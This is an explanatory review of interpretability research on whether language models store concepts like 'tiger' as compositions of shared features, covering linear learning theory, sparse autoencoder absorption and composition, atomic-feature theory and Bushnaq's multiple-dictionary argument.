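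More data can break the tie without producing the expected parts. Suppose the table also recorded paws, claws and a diet of meat, which the three cats have and the zebra lacks. The singular values would then be about 3.9, 1.4 and 1. The middle mode would separate the zebra from the lion and the tabby, so being a cat would have something close to its own axis. The weakest mode would separate the lion from the tabby. It would represent "large as opposed to striped", which has no name in English.

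"Cat" does better than "striped" here because several other properties come with it. Saxe and colleagues give a formula for whether a network can pick out a group of items that share properties in a noisy table. The group must score above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a group of 40 items that share 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it. A group of 500 items that share only one property scores 0.40, which is too low. The formula is only a rough guide for so few properties, but it suggests that training favours kinds of thing over single attributes.

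The hidden neurons are even less certain to match named properties, because the theory determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from small random weights. The two networks in a pair had different hidden neurons, but the similarities between items' hidden representations were nearly identical. When the starting weights were large, the similarities differed too.

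### The same modes in next-word prediction

Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested the theory on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it on 92 sentences about eight plants and animals, such as "robin can fly". It first learned which words follow "can" or "has" in general, and only later used attention to take the animal or plant into account. From then on, it learned stronger modes first, as the linear theory predicts. It separated plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine. For a while it increasingly predicted that the pine has leaves, but this trend reversed as the mode that separates the two trees began to develop.

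One mode tracked an alternation between red and yellow across three pairs of items, another part that nobody would have listed in advance. The similarities between the eight words had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in ten large language models. This is modest support, because eight words give only 28 pairs and the split between plants and animals could account for much of the agreement. The task was also too simple to need the feed-forward layer or to make the attention head learn which positions to attend to.

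Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived similar modes for next-word prediction in general. Their table records only whether a word ever follows a given context, not how often. In a small artificial example, animals had a negative sign on one mode, mammals on two, and felines on three, and no single mode stood for "feline". A component that responds to felines would have to combine several readings, much as a conjunction neuron does. The derivation assumes that the model can choose a vector freely for every context and has at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary, but large language models have far fewer dimensions.

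Ties occur in real vocabularies too. In Nava and Wyart's theory of word hierarchies, the split between birds and fish and the split between flowers and trees are equally strong. Word statistics therefore fix the plane that contains both splits, but not the two directions within it. Irregularities in the text determine which mixtures of the two splits appear, so Nava and Wyart compared whole subspaces with their predictions.

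### Analogies from independent attributes

Under some conditions, training recovers the properties that people name. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes. It assumes that every combination of attributes exists as a word, and that each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others.

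Suppose two words appear near each other 1.5 times as often as chance for each attribute they share, and half as often for each one on which they differ. With "large", "striped" and "cat" as the attributes, the figures near the word "tiger" are:

| Word near "tiger" | Calculation | Ratio to chance | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 3.375 | 1.22 |
| lion | 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
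| zebra | 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| horse | 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.98 |

Going from tiger to lion removes the stripes, and so does going from zebra to horse. The ratio falls by 2.25 in one case and 0.75 in the other, but the logarithm falls by 1.10 in both. Near any other word, the logarithm also changes by the same amount for both pairs. An embedding built from the logarithms therefore satisfies tiger − lion = zebra − horse exactly, and needs at most one more dimension than there are attributes. An embedding built from the ratios satisfies the equation only approximately, and only if the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the embedding has few dimensions.

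The result doesn't require a complete vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked very well. The analogies also still work after every direct pairing that illustrates them is removed, such as all the times "king" occurs near "queen". Other researchers had found the same in real text.

Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory on real data, using embeddings built from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand" is to "hands" as "rat" is to "rats". As predicted, logarithms gave better results than raw ratios and kept their advantage as the number of dimensions grew. This supports the general form of the theory. But many of the analogies concern grammar or geography, such as superlatives and nationalities, so they provide little evidence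 about properties such as stripes.

In this theory, when attributes differ in strength and each applies to half the words, the main modes are the attributes themselves. "Striped" would then have its own axis, unlike in the four-animal table, where the properties aren't independent. Removing words at random leaves the attributes nearly independent, but real vocabularies have systematic gaps. For example, few animals have paws without claws, and such bundles gave "cat" an advantage over "striped". Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover hierarchical attributes or ambiguous words such as "bank".

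### When the "striped" directions aren't parallel

The attribute theory also gives each combination of attributes just one word, so it doesn't need facts that are true only of tigers. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) allows for such facts. It studies two yes-or-no properties and four kinds of item, for example "striped" and "cat" for the properties and the tiger, lion, zebra and horse for the items. The paper measures the cosine between tiger − lion and zebra − horse. A cosine of 1 means the network has the same "striped" direction for cats and horses.

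For a two-layer linear network whose output weights are always at their best values, the cosine ends up at

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x compares the strength of two patterns in the inputs, and ν_y compares their strength in the targets. One pattern is "striped", and the other is its interaction with "cat", which groups the tiger with the horse and the lion with the zebra. If each animal has a separate input, ν_x is 1. If the targets are just the two properties, coded as +1 and −1, ν_y is 0 and the directions become parallel. Giving each animal one private fact, such as Bengal for the tiger, raises ν_y to 0.2 and lowers their cosine to 0.38. With four private facts each, the cosine is 0.17.

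This complicates testing a probe on a held-out animal such as the okapi. Suppose a probe learns to detect stripes in cats with an error rate of 2.3%. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, if the two groups are equally spread out, its error rate on horses and zebras would also be 2.3% with a cosine of 1, but about 22% with a cosine of 0.38. An intermediate result could therefore mean that the model has a shared "striped" component and also stores facts about individual animals.

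The cosine can also rise and then fall during training, as it did in an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, where it levelled off well below 1. In the linear theory, the cosine can fall because the network learns the shared property before the weaker interaction. More layers raise the cosine, while non-linear functions lower it, so neurons' outputs are less parallel than their inputs. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this loss of parallelism in the image model DINOv3 and in Google's Gemma 4, where removing the non-linear step helped probes to generalise. In networks with ReLU neurons, the result depends more on the inputs and less on what the network has to predict, so the exact values for the four animals wouldn't apply to them.

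### The first steps of a transformer

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for a transformer's attention matrices at the start of training, which none of these theories does. The formulas use three tables of word statistics. The bigram table records which words directly follow which, and links "red" to "ball" and "truck". The interchangeability table compares words by what comes just before them, and links "happy" to "sad" and "excited". The context table records which words occur anywhere earlier in the text, and links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

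The output matrix starts out as a multiple of the bigram table. The value matrix, which serves as the OV matrix here, combines the context and bigram tables, while the QK matrix draws on all three tables. The matrices also grow at different rates. If the number of steps times the learning rate is 0.02, the multipliers are roughly 0.02 for the output matrix, 0.0002 for the value matrix and 0.00000002 for the QK matrix. The model therefore first learns which word tends to come next, and much more slowly learns which words to attend to.

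Suppose the head attends to the word "stripes" in a text. The formulas raise the scores of words that often come later in texts about stripes, such as "tiger" and "zebra", and of words interchangeable with those. The score of "lion" would probably rise too, because "lion" follows much the same words as "tiger". The link between tigers and stripes is then spread over several matrices, as the distribution claim predicts, but it is a link between words, and the formulas don't require a "striped" feature that the animals share.

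Im and colleagues assume very small starting weights and a transformer with no feed-forward layers. The residual stream has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so words don't have to share directions. The guarantee also covers very few training steps, only the first five in their own experiment with three layers, sequences of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005.

The formulas held for much longer than that in an experiment on simple children's stories limited to 3,000 different words. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the level of random guessing, to 5.35. That is equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words, so the model was still poor.

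Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open 24-layer model with feed-forward layers and several heads per layer. They couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly, so they compared the relationships between tokens that the weights produce. The agreement was very strong in almost every layer early in training, then weakened gradually, beginning with the earlier layers. Heads in the middle layers were the first to specialise. The comparison stops at step 512 of the 143,000-step training run.

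A model probably learns most of what it knows about tigers after that point, and the linear theories can't explain this later learning. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation and the binding of items to roles among the things a linear network can't capture. The equations also don't describe a neuron that adds related patterns one after another, as Cammarata observed with "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Nor do they cover a neuron that fires only when "large", "striped" and "cat" are all present, because it needs a non-linear feed-forward layer.

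## Whether learned features break down into smaller ones

Even if a model learns shared components such as "striped", sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for finding them, may hide them. SAE training penalises active latents, so a single "red triangle" latent can incur a smaller penalty than separate "red" and "triangle" latents active together.

### Why one latent costs less than two

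Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, and there are three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, and every coloured shape would activate two of them. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination, so only one would be active at a time. If the colours and shapes always have the same strength, both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations because fewer latents are active.

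Using one "red triangle" latent instead of separate "red" and "triangle" latents reduces the sparsity penalty by an amount that depends on how the penalty is calculated. If it counts active latents, it falls from 2 to 1. Some SAEs instead add up the latents' values. If the "red" and "triangle" directions are perpendicular unit vectors and each latent has a value of 1, the penalty is 2. A single "red triangle" latent with a unit-length direction needs a value of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41.

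The same problem arises when an SAE is trained on a model that represents tigers, lions, tabbies and zebras using three directions, "large", "striped" and "cat". With one latent per direction, an average of 2.25 latents are active per animal. With a fourth latent, each animal can have its own, and the average drops to 1. Because SAE training favors fewer active latents, the SAE would learn one latent per animal, even though the model builds all four animals from three directions. Finding a "tiger" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate direction for tigers.

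*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024), an early statement of the argument, added that combinations can displace rare features. If two features often occur together and a third is rare, an SAE with three latents may do best by learning the two common features and their combination, and leaving out the third. A commenter on the post described the extreme case, a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation, which would have perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity but reveal no structure.

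Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on networks whose features they knew. Each network had two hidden dimensions and stored four features in directions like the points of a compass. Each input combined one feature from the north-south pair with one from the east-west pair. The sparse autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, such as north-east, which combine two features.

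In the first version of the experiment, the two features in an input always had equal strength, so the data lay only on the diagonals. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers agreed with a critic that this made the diagonals the real features. A later version is harder to dismiss because three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, and SAEs still didn't reliably find the original four.

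The researchers expect the problem to shrink as the number of possible combinations grows. With ten colours and ten shapes, each colour appears in a tenth of the inputs and each combination in a hundredth. But this doesn't help when a combination is itself common, such as "large", "striped" and "cat" in texts about tigers.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. A latent for mathematics might become one for algebra and one for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lower-case "l". Splits like this needn't cause trouble, since the two latents together still cover the broad concept.

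Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount in that direction.

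They then tested whether the model used this contribution to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent hurt performance far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this absorption happens. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues made one feature active on 25% of inputs and another on 5%, but only when the first was also active. Separate latents for the two would give an average of 0.30 active latents per input. If the second latent absorbs the first feature, only one latent is active when both features are present, and the average falls to 0.25. The SAE learned to absorb the feature, though it recovered all the features perfectly when they were independent.

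Tigers are cats, so a "tiger" latent could absorb "cat" in the same way. The "cat" latent would then not activate on tigers, and anyone reading the list of active latents might conclude that the model doesn't treat tigers as cats.

The "short" experiment is also some of the better evidence that words have reusable parts. The latent for a single word contained a component that many other words share, and the model depended on that component, though it concerns spelling rather than meaning.

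Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. They also describe an opposite problem, hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features into one.

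New training methods reduce some of these problems. One, *C²R* (2026), lowered both absorption and the overlap between latents' directions in models of about 2 and 8 billion weights. But low overlap doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own parts. Penalising overlap didn't help in Anders and colleagues' toy networks, because the diagonals of a compass are as far apart as its main points, so the penalty doesn't favour either set.

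### Taking latents apart

If latents are combinations, it may be possible to decompose them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE that they trained on another SAE's latents. They took the write directions of 49,152 latents from one layer of GPT-2 small and had the meta-SAE rebuild each direction from a list of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time. Some of the results look like recipes:

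| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with capital "E" |
| Rugby | sports activities, words starting with "R", Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model wrote the descriptions of the meta-latents, so Leask and colleagues tested whether they were informative. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

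The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. By a rough estimate, a meta-SAE of this size would explain 10 to 20% if the directions were random, so the latents clearly share components. The other 45% may include components specific to Einstein or to rugby, like the identity component that separates an albino tiger from a lion, or shared components that were too rare to be assigned one of the meta-SAE's 2,304 latents.

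Some ingredients are associations rather than parts in the ordinary sense. Californian cities, for example, wouldn't appear in any definition of Android. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in recipes for images in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*. They built bird species out of the scores that models such as CLIP gave to simpler properties, like wing colour. The recipes were useful for recognising birds but didn't match the way people describe them. This doesn't count against the storage claim, which allows a model to store any ingredients that help it predict text.

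A more serious limitation is that a meta-SAE also favours sums of few directions, and its only inputs are directions another SAE has learned. Leask and colleagues found that its meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent with the most similar latent from such an SAE made reconstruction only slightly worse. These results make it more likely that the ingredients come from GPT-2's activations and not just from the way the larger SAE divided them up, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses the "German" part of "Einstein" separately from the "scientist" part.

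Small SAEs don't give a complete list of basic features either. Leask and colleagues used a method called stitching to move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If this improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". The researchers conclude that no size of SAE gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and whether any single dictionary could contain all of a model's features is a separate question.

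In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to prevent composite latents during training by penalising those that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild. In GPT-2 large, a latent for the word "too" was replaced by separate latents for "excessively" and "also". On average, the correlation between pairs of latents fell by 7.5%. Interpretability rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 51.6% of latents improved. The strongest penalty Levinson tried made latents more correlated. Levinson also allows that a latent for "Einstein" may still be worthwhile, which is reasonable if the aim is a short description.

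### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that models have a fixed set of indivisible features. They postulate a stricter version of the additive account, in which a model's vector is a sum of the directions of atomic features, or atoms, in various amounts. The amounts can't be negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be far enough apart that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. This condition excludes, for example, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, and it guarantees that two different sparse descriptions never give the same vector.

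They prove that this dictionary is unique if every set of K atoms occurs together in sufficiently varied amounts. No other well-behaved dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active atoms, and one with fewer atoms in total needs at least twice as many active atoms for some vectors.

This is consistent with the red triangle example, where a larger dictionary needed only one active latent instead of two. A single latent can match two only if the ingredients always come in the same proportions. Suppose an input contains "red" with a value of 1 and "triangle" with a value of 0.3. The closest a "red triangle" latent can get is 0.65 of each, which leaves about 22% of the vector's squared length unexplained.

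A stored combination for "tiger" may be such a case. If the embedding of "tiger" always supplies the same amounts of "large", "striped" and "cat", one latent can represent the combination perfectly. The theorem also requires every set of K atoms to occur, including sets that pair "red" with "blue". So it doesn't guarantee that a real model's atoms will be "large", "striped" and "cat" rather than "tiger".

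Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom, and the theory's recovery principle covers this case. Suppose an SAE has m latents and allows a suitable number of them to be active. An atom that is active on a share pᵢ of inputs is then certain to be recovered if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger SAE has a smaller T(m), so more atoms pass the test.

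Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree with no pavement, which takes both the new word and another for "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better.

The guarantee is weak. If the nth most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, the number of latents. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms, ignoring the constant factor. The researchers' simulations recovered a much larger share.

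The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger SAE.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share latents for features that are common in both.
3. Sufficiently large SAEs have latents for broad concepts as well as for the narrower concepts under them.

The third prediction goes against the usual expectation that latents keep splitting as SAEs grow. To test the predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two large embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts for training.

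The test of the first prediction counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 73% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE, and 69% in the Nemotron one, had a match in all five larger SAEs. The test of the second prediction compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. These SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The overlap was at most 15% with principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions in data.

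The cosine threshold is too low to rule out composition. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and equally strong, a "red triangle" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for "red". In the example with three colours and three shapes, each of the six simple latents could match a different one of the nine combinations, so the first prediction would appear to hold even if every simple latent had disappeared.

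Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they were active, which gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. This is better evidence because, if all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the activity of "red" and "red triangle" has a correlation of only 0.5, well below the same threshold of 0.7.

To test the third prediction, they looked for latents that corresponded to known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Recovery at each level was best in the two largest sizes. For three of the Gemini SAEs, the table shows the share of items with each longer prefix that activated the latent that best matched the prefix "a".

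| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the general latent for "a". Peng and colleagues call such latents molecules. The "ab" latent, for example, was roughly 0.85 times the atom for "ab" plus 0.36 times the atom for "a". However, they used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so these figures can't show that those latents are themselves indivisible.

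The dip in the middle also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs have as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that splitting results mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. It would also help reconcile their findings with those of Leask and colleagues, whose larger SAEs tended to represent the same information with fewer active latents, whereas Peng and colleagues had raised the limit from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest.

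Even the theory doesn't fully determine the directions when one category contains another. Every tiger is a cat, so one can subtract some of the "cat" direction from the "tiger" direction and compensate by making the "cat" latent more active on tigers. The total vector stays the same, and so do the inputs on which each latent is active. The theory can therefore predict that a large SAE will have latents for both "cat" and "tiger", but not whether the "tiger" direction contains "cat". The experiments also used embedding models, so they don't show how a language model's later layers use the features.

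### Adding up the effects of latents

If a model uses latents as separate parts, the effect of removing two together should be about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of task, such as choosing the correct verb form or recalling a fact.

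For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of these latents, removed each subset while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and measured how the model's output changed. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that the additive model does not explain.

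The residual can be small even when the interaction is sizeable. Suppose a score is 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with only one and 3 with both, so their joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of their separate effects. The best additive model predicts −0.25, 1.25 and 2.75, which leaves a residual of only about 5%. For the neuron that activates only when "large", "striped" and "cat" are all present, the residual is 57%.

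Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median residual ranged from 1.5 to 8.2%. Adding up separate effects therefore predicted most of the variation. Including the effects of pairs improved the predictions in every case and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

Ma and colleagues compared the latents with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures covered the same part of the activation space and had the same total, but their residuals were higher than the latents' in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 12% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the latents, though in some other cases the two were almost equal. These results are good evidence that an SAE's latents are often closer than arbitrary directions to the units that later layers treat separately.

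Merging two features into one latent can lower the residual, so a small residual isn't evidence that latents are indivisible. If "red" and "triangle" interact strongly but share a latent, the researchers can only remove them together, and the residual doesn't include their interaction. A small residual is also less informative if one latent has most of the effect, because the residual will then be small whether or not the other latents interact.

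Effects added up less well when Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding directions instead of removing active latents. They tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions, spread over 16 layers, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions. Summing the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. This is a harder test of whether effects add up, because later layers can react to changes made in earlier ones.

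### When a description gets longer

Another test changes the input and tracks which latents are active. If the latents for a noun are its parts, an adjective should add latents without removing the existing ones, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put 200 nouns into sentences like "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives and compared the active latents at the noun.

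Typically 20 to 60% of the original latents disappeared, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Results were broadly similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion weights. When the researchers trained sufficiently wide SAEs on artificial sums of known features, the SAEs mostly kept the expected latents, so the disappearance wasn't inevitable.

Some losses are expected, since a latent for "noun directly after 'a'" should switch off when an adjective comes before the noun, as should echo features that record the previous word. The measure also treats a barely active latent like a very active one. Many lost latents had been active at earlier layers, and about 80% of these ended up near their activation threshold at the noun rather than strongly suppressed.

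Absorption could also contribute, if a "yellow shovel" latent replaces the one for "shovel". But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, a variant designed to reduce absorption, so absorption probably isn't the main cause. They also consider interference between overlapping latents too weak to explain losses this large.

Another experiment tested whether concepts with more latents in common are closer in meaning. If so, "robin" should share more latents with "bird" than "penguin" does. In most categories, overlap in latents barely correlated with human judgements of typicality. The models' full vectors also did poorly on this test, so the SAEs aren't the only cause. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the active latents for "robin" are simply a list of the features that people consider typical of birds.

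### One model behind all four results

A single model could produce all of these findings, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose the model builds "striped cat" by adding "striped" and "cat", and an SAE with a strict limit on active latents has one latent for "cat" and another for "striped cat". When a text changes from "cat" to "striped cat", the "cat" latent switches off, as in Bolik and colleagues' experiment. A meta-SAE could still split the "striped cat" latent into "striped" and "cat". An SAE with a looser limit might have "cat" active in both texts, as Peng and colleagues predict. If later layers simply add up their inputs, removing latents would have additive effects.

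The example relies on absorption, which doesn't seem to explain most of the lost latents. The rest may reflect the model's own computation. By a middle layer, attention has copied information about "yellow" to the position of "shovel", and neurons may have responded to the combination in ways that a sum wouldn't predict. This is compatible with the small additivity residuals, because Ma and colleagues kept the text fixed and removed latents only after those earlier layers had run. In most of their comparisons, the residuals were larger when they removed latents at an earlier layer, with more computation still to come. For copying a name in Mistral, the residual was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24.

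None of these results settles whether the latent for "tiger" contains a "striped" part that the model uses. The experiment on "short" suggests a test: researchers could estimate a "striped" direction from other animals, remove only that component from the "tiger" latent, and ask the model about the tiger's coat and diet. If only the answers about the coat got worse, the model would be using "striped" as a part of "tiger", even if no "striped" latent had been active.

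## Whether a model has one set of primitives or several

Most of the methods described so far look for a single list of features that add up to the model's activations. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, argues that a model may have no such list, even if every feature is a simple direction. If so, whether "tiger" is primitive or derived depends on which part of the model is using the concept.

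### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq separates three assumptions that researchers often make together:

1. Each feature has a single number as its value.
2. The model can read this value, at least approximately, by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction.
3. The activations are the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its value.

Only the last assumption makes the features a dictionary for the activations. Bushnaq's counterexample is a hypothetical model in which the last assumption fails but the other two hold.

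The model has features for a thousand animals, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot", all in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty attribute directions, including size, furriness and tail length, span this subspace, so each animal's vector is a particular combination of attribute values. Few animals are active at once, but each active animal has a nonzero value on most of the attributes.

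Some circuits read animal directions, such as one that stores facts about elephants and reads the "elephant" direction. Others read attribute directions, such as one that uses "furriness" to predict that people with allergies might have trouble. The "size" direction also applies to houses and economies, so a circuit about economic growth might read it in a text that mentions no animals.

Either list accounts for the activations by itself:

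x = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ c′ⱼf′ⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the thousand animals and the second over the fifty attributes. Adding the two sums gives 2x, which counts everything twice. In the four-animal example, the tiger's vector is (1, 1, 1), but "tiger" plus "large", "striped" and "cat" comes to (2, 2, 2).

Halving every value corrects the total, but the values no longer match what the circuits read. When an elephant is present, the elephant circuit reads 1, but the "elephant" entry in the combined list is ½. The other half comes from the fifty attributes, so a diagram of the model would have to connect the circuit to all of them.

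Using only one of the lists makes some circuits look simple and others very complicated. With the animal list, the circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections. With the attribute list, Bushnaq's example of a circuit that links cats in space to rainbows needs about fifty connections just to represent "cat".

"Tiger" could likewise be a basic feature for one circuit and a bundle of attributes for another. A circuit that stores the link with Bengal would read the direction for "tiger" itself, while a circuit that predicts an animal's coat colour would read one or two of the tiger's attributes. Both circuits could be in the same layer and read the same vector.

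### Why a cute rabbit is cuter than "cute"

Packing a thousand animals into fifty dimensions makes the readings inexact. Suppose the attribute directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each animal is a unit vector spread evenly over them. An animal's value on each attribute is then plus or minus 1/√50, or about 0.14. Two unrelated animals typically have a dot product of about this size too, so "elephant" overlaps with "pink" about as much as with "parrot". Some pairs are much closer, and if the animal vectors were random, the closest of the half a million pairs would have a dot product of around 0.6.

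A model can represent a cute rabbit by adding the "cute" direction to the "rabbit" direction. If rabbits are already somewhat cute, the readings are:

| Vector | Reading of "cute" | Reading of "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| cute | 1 | 0.14 |
| rabbit | 0.14 | 1 |
| rabbit + cute | 1.14 | 1.14 |

A cute rabbit has a higher reading on "cute" than "cute" does alone. Bushnaq doesn't find this strange, and says human associations seem to work in a similar way. The effect is reversed for a tiny elephant. If "elephant" has a value of −0.14 on "tiny", the readings for "tiny" and "elephant" both fall to 0.86, which is still enough for a circuit to retrieve facts about elephants.

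The model could also give the "exampledon", Bushnaq's invented species that looks like a tiny elephant, its own vector. That vector would be a different point in the fifty-dimensional space from "elephant" plus "tiny", and circuits could store separate facts about the exampledon.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the counterexample argued that this model has no real notion of an elephant. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model can't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. To tell them apart, it would need an identity component, like the one that separates an albino tiger from a lion.

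Bushnaq concedes that the model can't combine an elephant with arbitrary attributes, but says a model with random feature directions couldn't either. In fifty dimensions, such a model could have only about seven (√50) attributes active at once. If seven extra attributes each lowered the "elephant" reading by 0.14, the reading would fall almost to zero.

Bushnaq adds that the argument doesn't depend on leaving out identity components. The thousand animals could occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random direction. This version is more realistic, but a dictionary of fifty attributes and a thousand identity components would now reconstruct every animal without counting anything twice. If the elephant circuit reads only the identity component, that dictionary also matches the circuits, and the critics are right. If the circuit reads the whole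 elephant direction, part of its input comes through the attributes, so no single dictionary makes every circuit look simple and the counterexample still works.

A circuit gets a stronger signal by reading an animal's whole direction than by reading only its identity component. If attributes and identity each make up half of the animal's squared length, a circuit with a read direction of length 1 gets a signal of 1 from the whole vector but only 0.71 from the identity component. With random vectors, the typical interference from another animal is 0.1 in both cases. However, the signal from the whole vector changes when an elephant has unusual attributes. This matters little if nearly all the elephants in the training text are ordinary. One critic made a similar point, that a circuit might read "elephant" and "grey" together because pink elephants never came up in training.

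The critics also argued that the attributes are the model's true base units, and that the animals are just common combinations of them, like the "red triangle" latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bushnaq answers that neurons are base units in the same sense, since every feature is some combination of neurons, yet describing a model neuron by neuron can leave its computation unintelligible. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a readable account of the circuits, but it doesn't affect the claim about storage. If the vector for "elephant" is entirely a sum of shared attributes, the model has stored it as a composition, even if some circuits use only the total.

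Another objection is that fine-tuning, or additional training on new data, can add attributes. Suppose it teaches the model which animals' names score highly in Scrabble. Old circuits, such as one for elephants' fear of mice, would still respond to the old bundle of attributes, while new circuits would respond to a bundle that includes the Scrabble score. Unless the two bundles share an identity component, it isn't clear that both sets of circuits are about elephants.

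Bushnaq accepts that the two bundles would be different features and says a good method should show them as related but distinct. Ordinary models would have the same problem if fine-tuning moved the "elephant" direction slightly. The difference would also be small, since the old and new directions would have a cosine of 0.99 if the Scrabble score had the same weight as each of the fifty older attributes.

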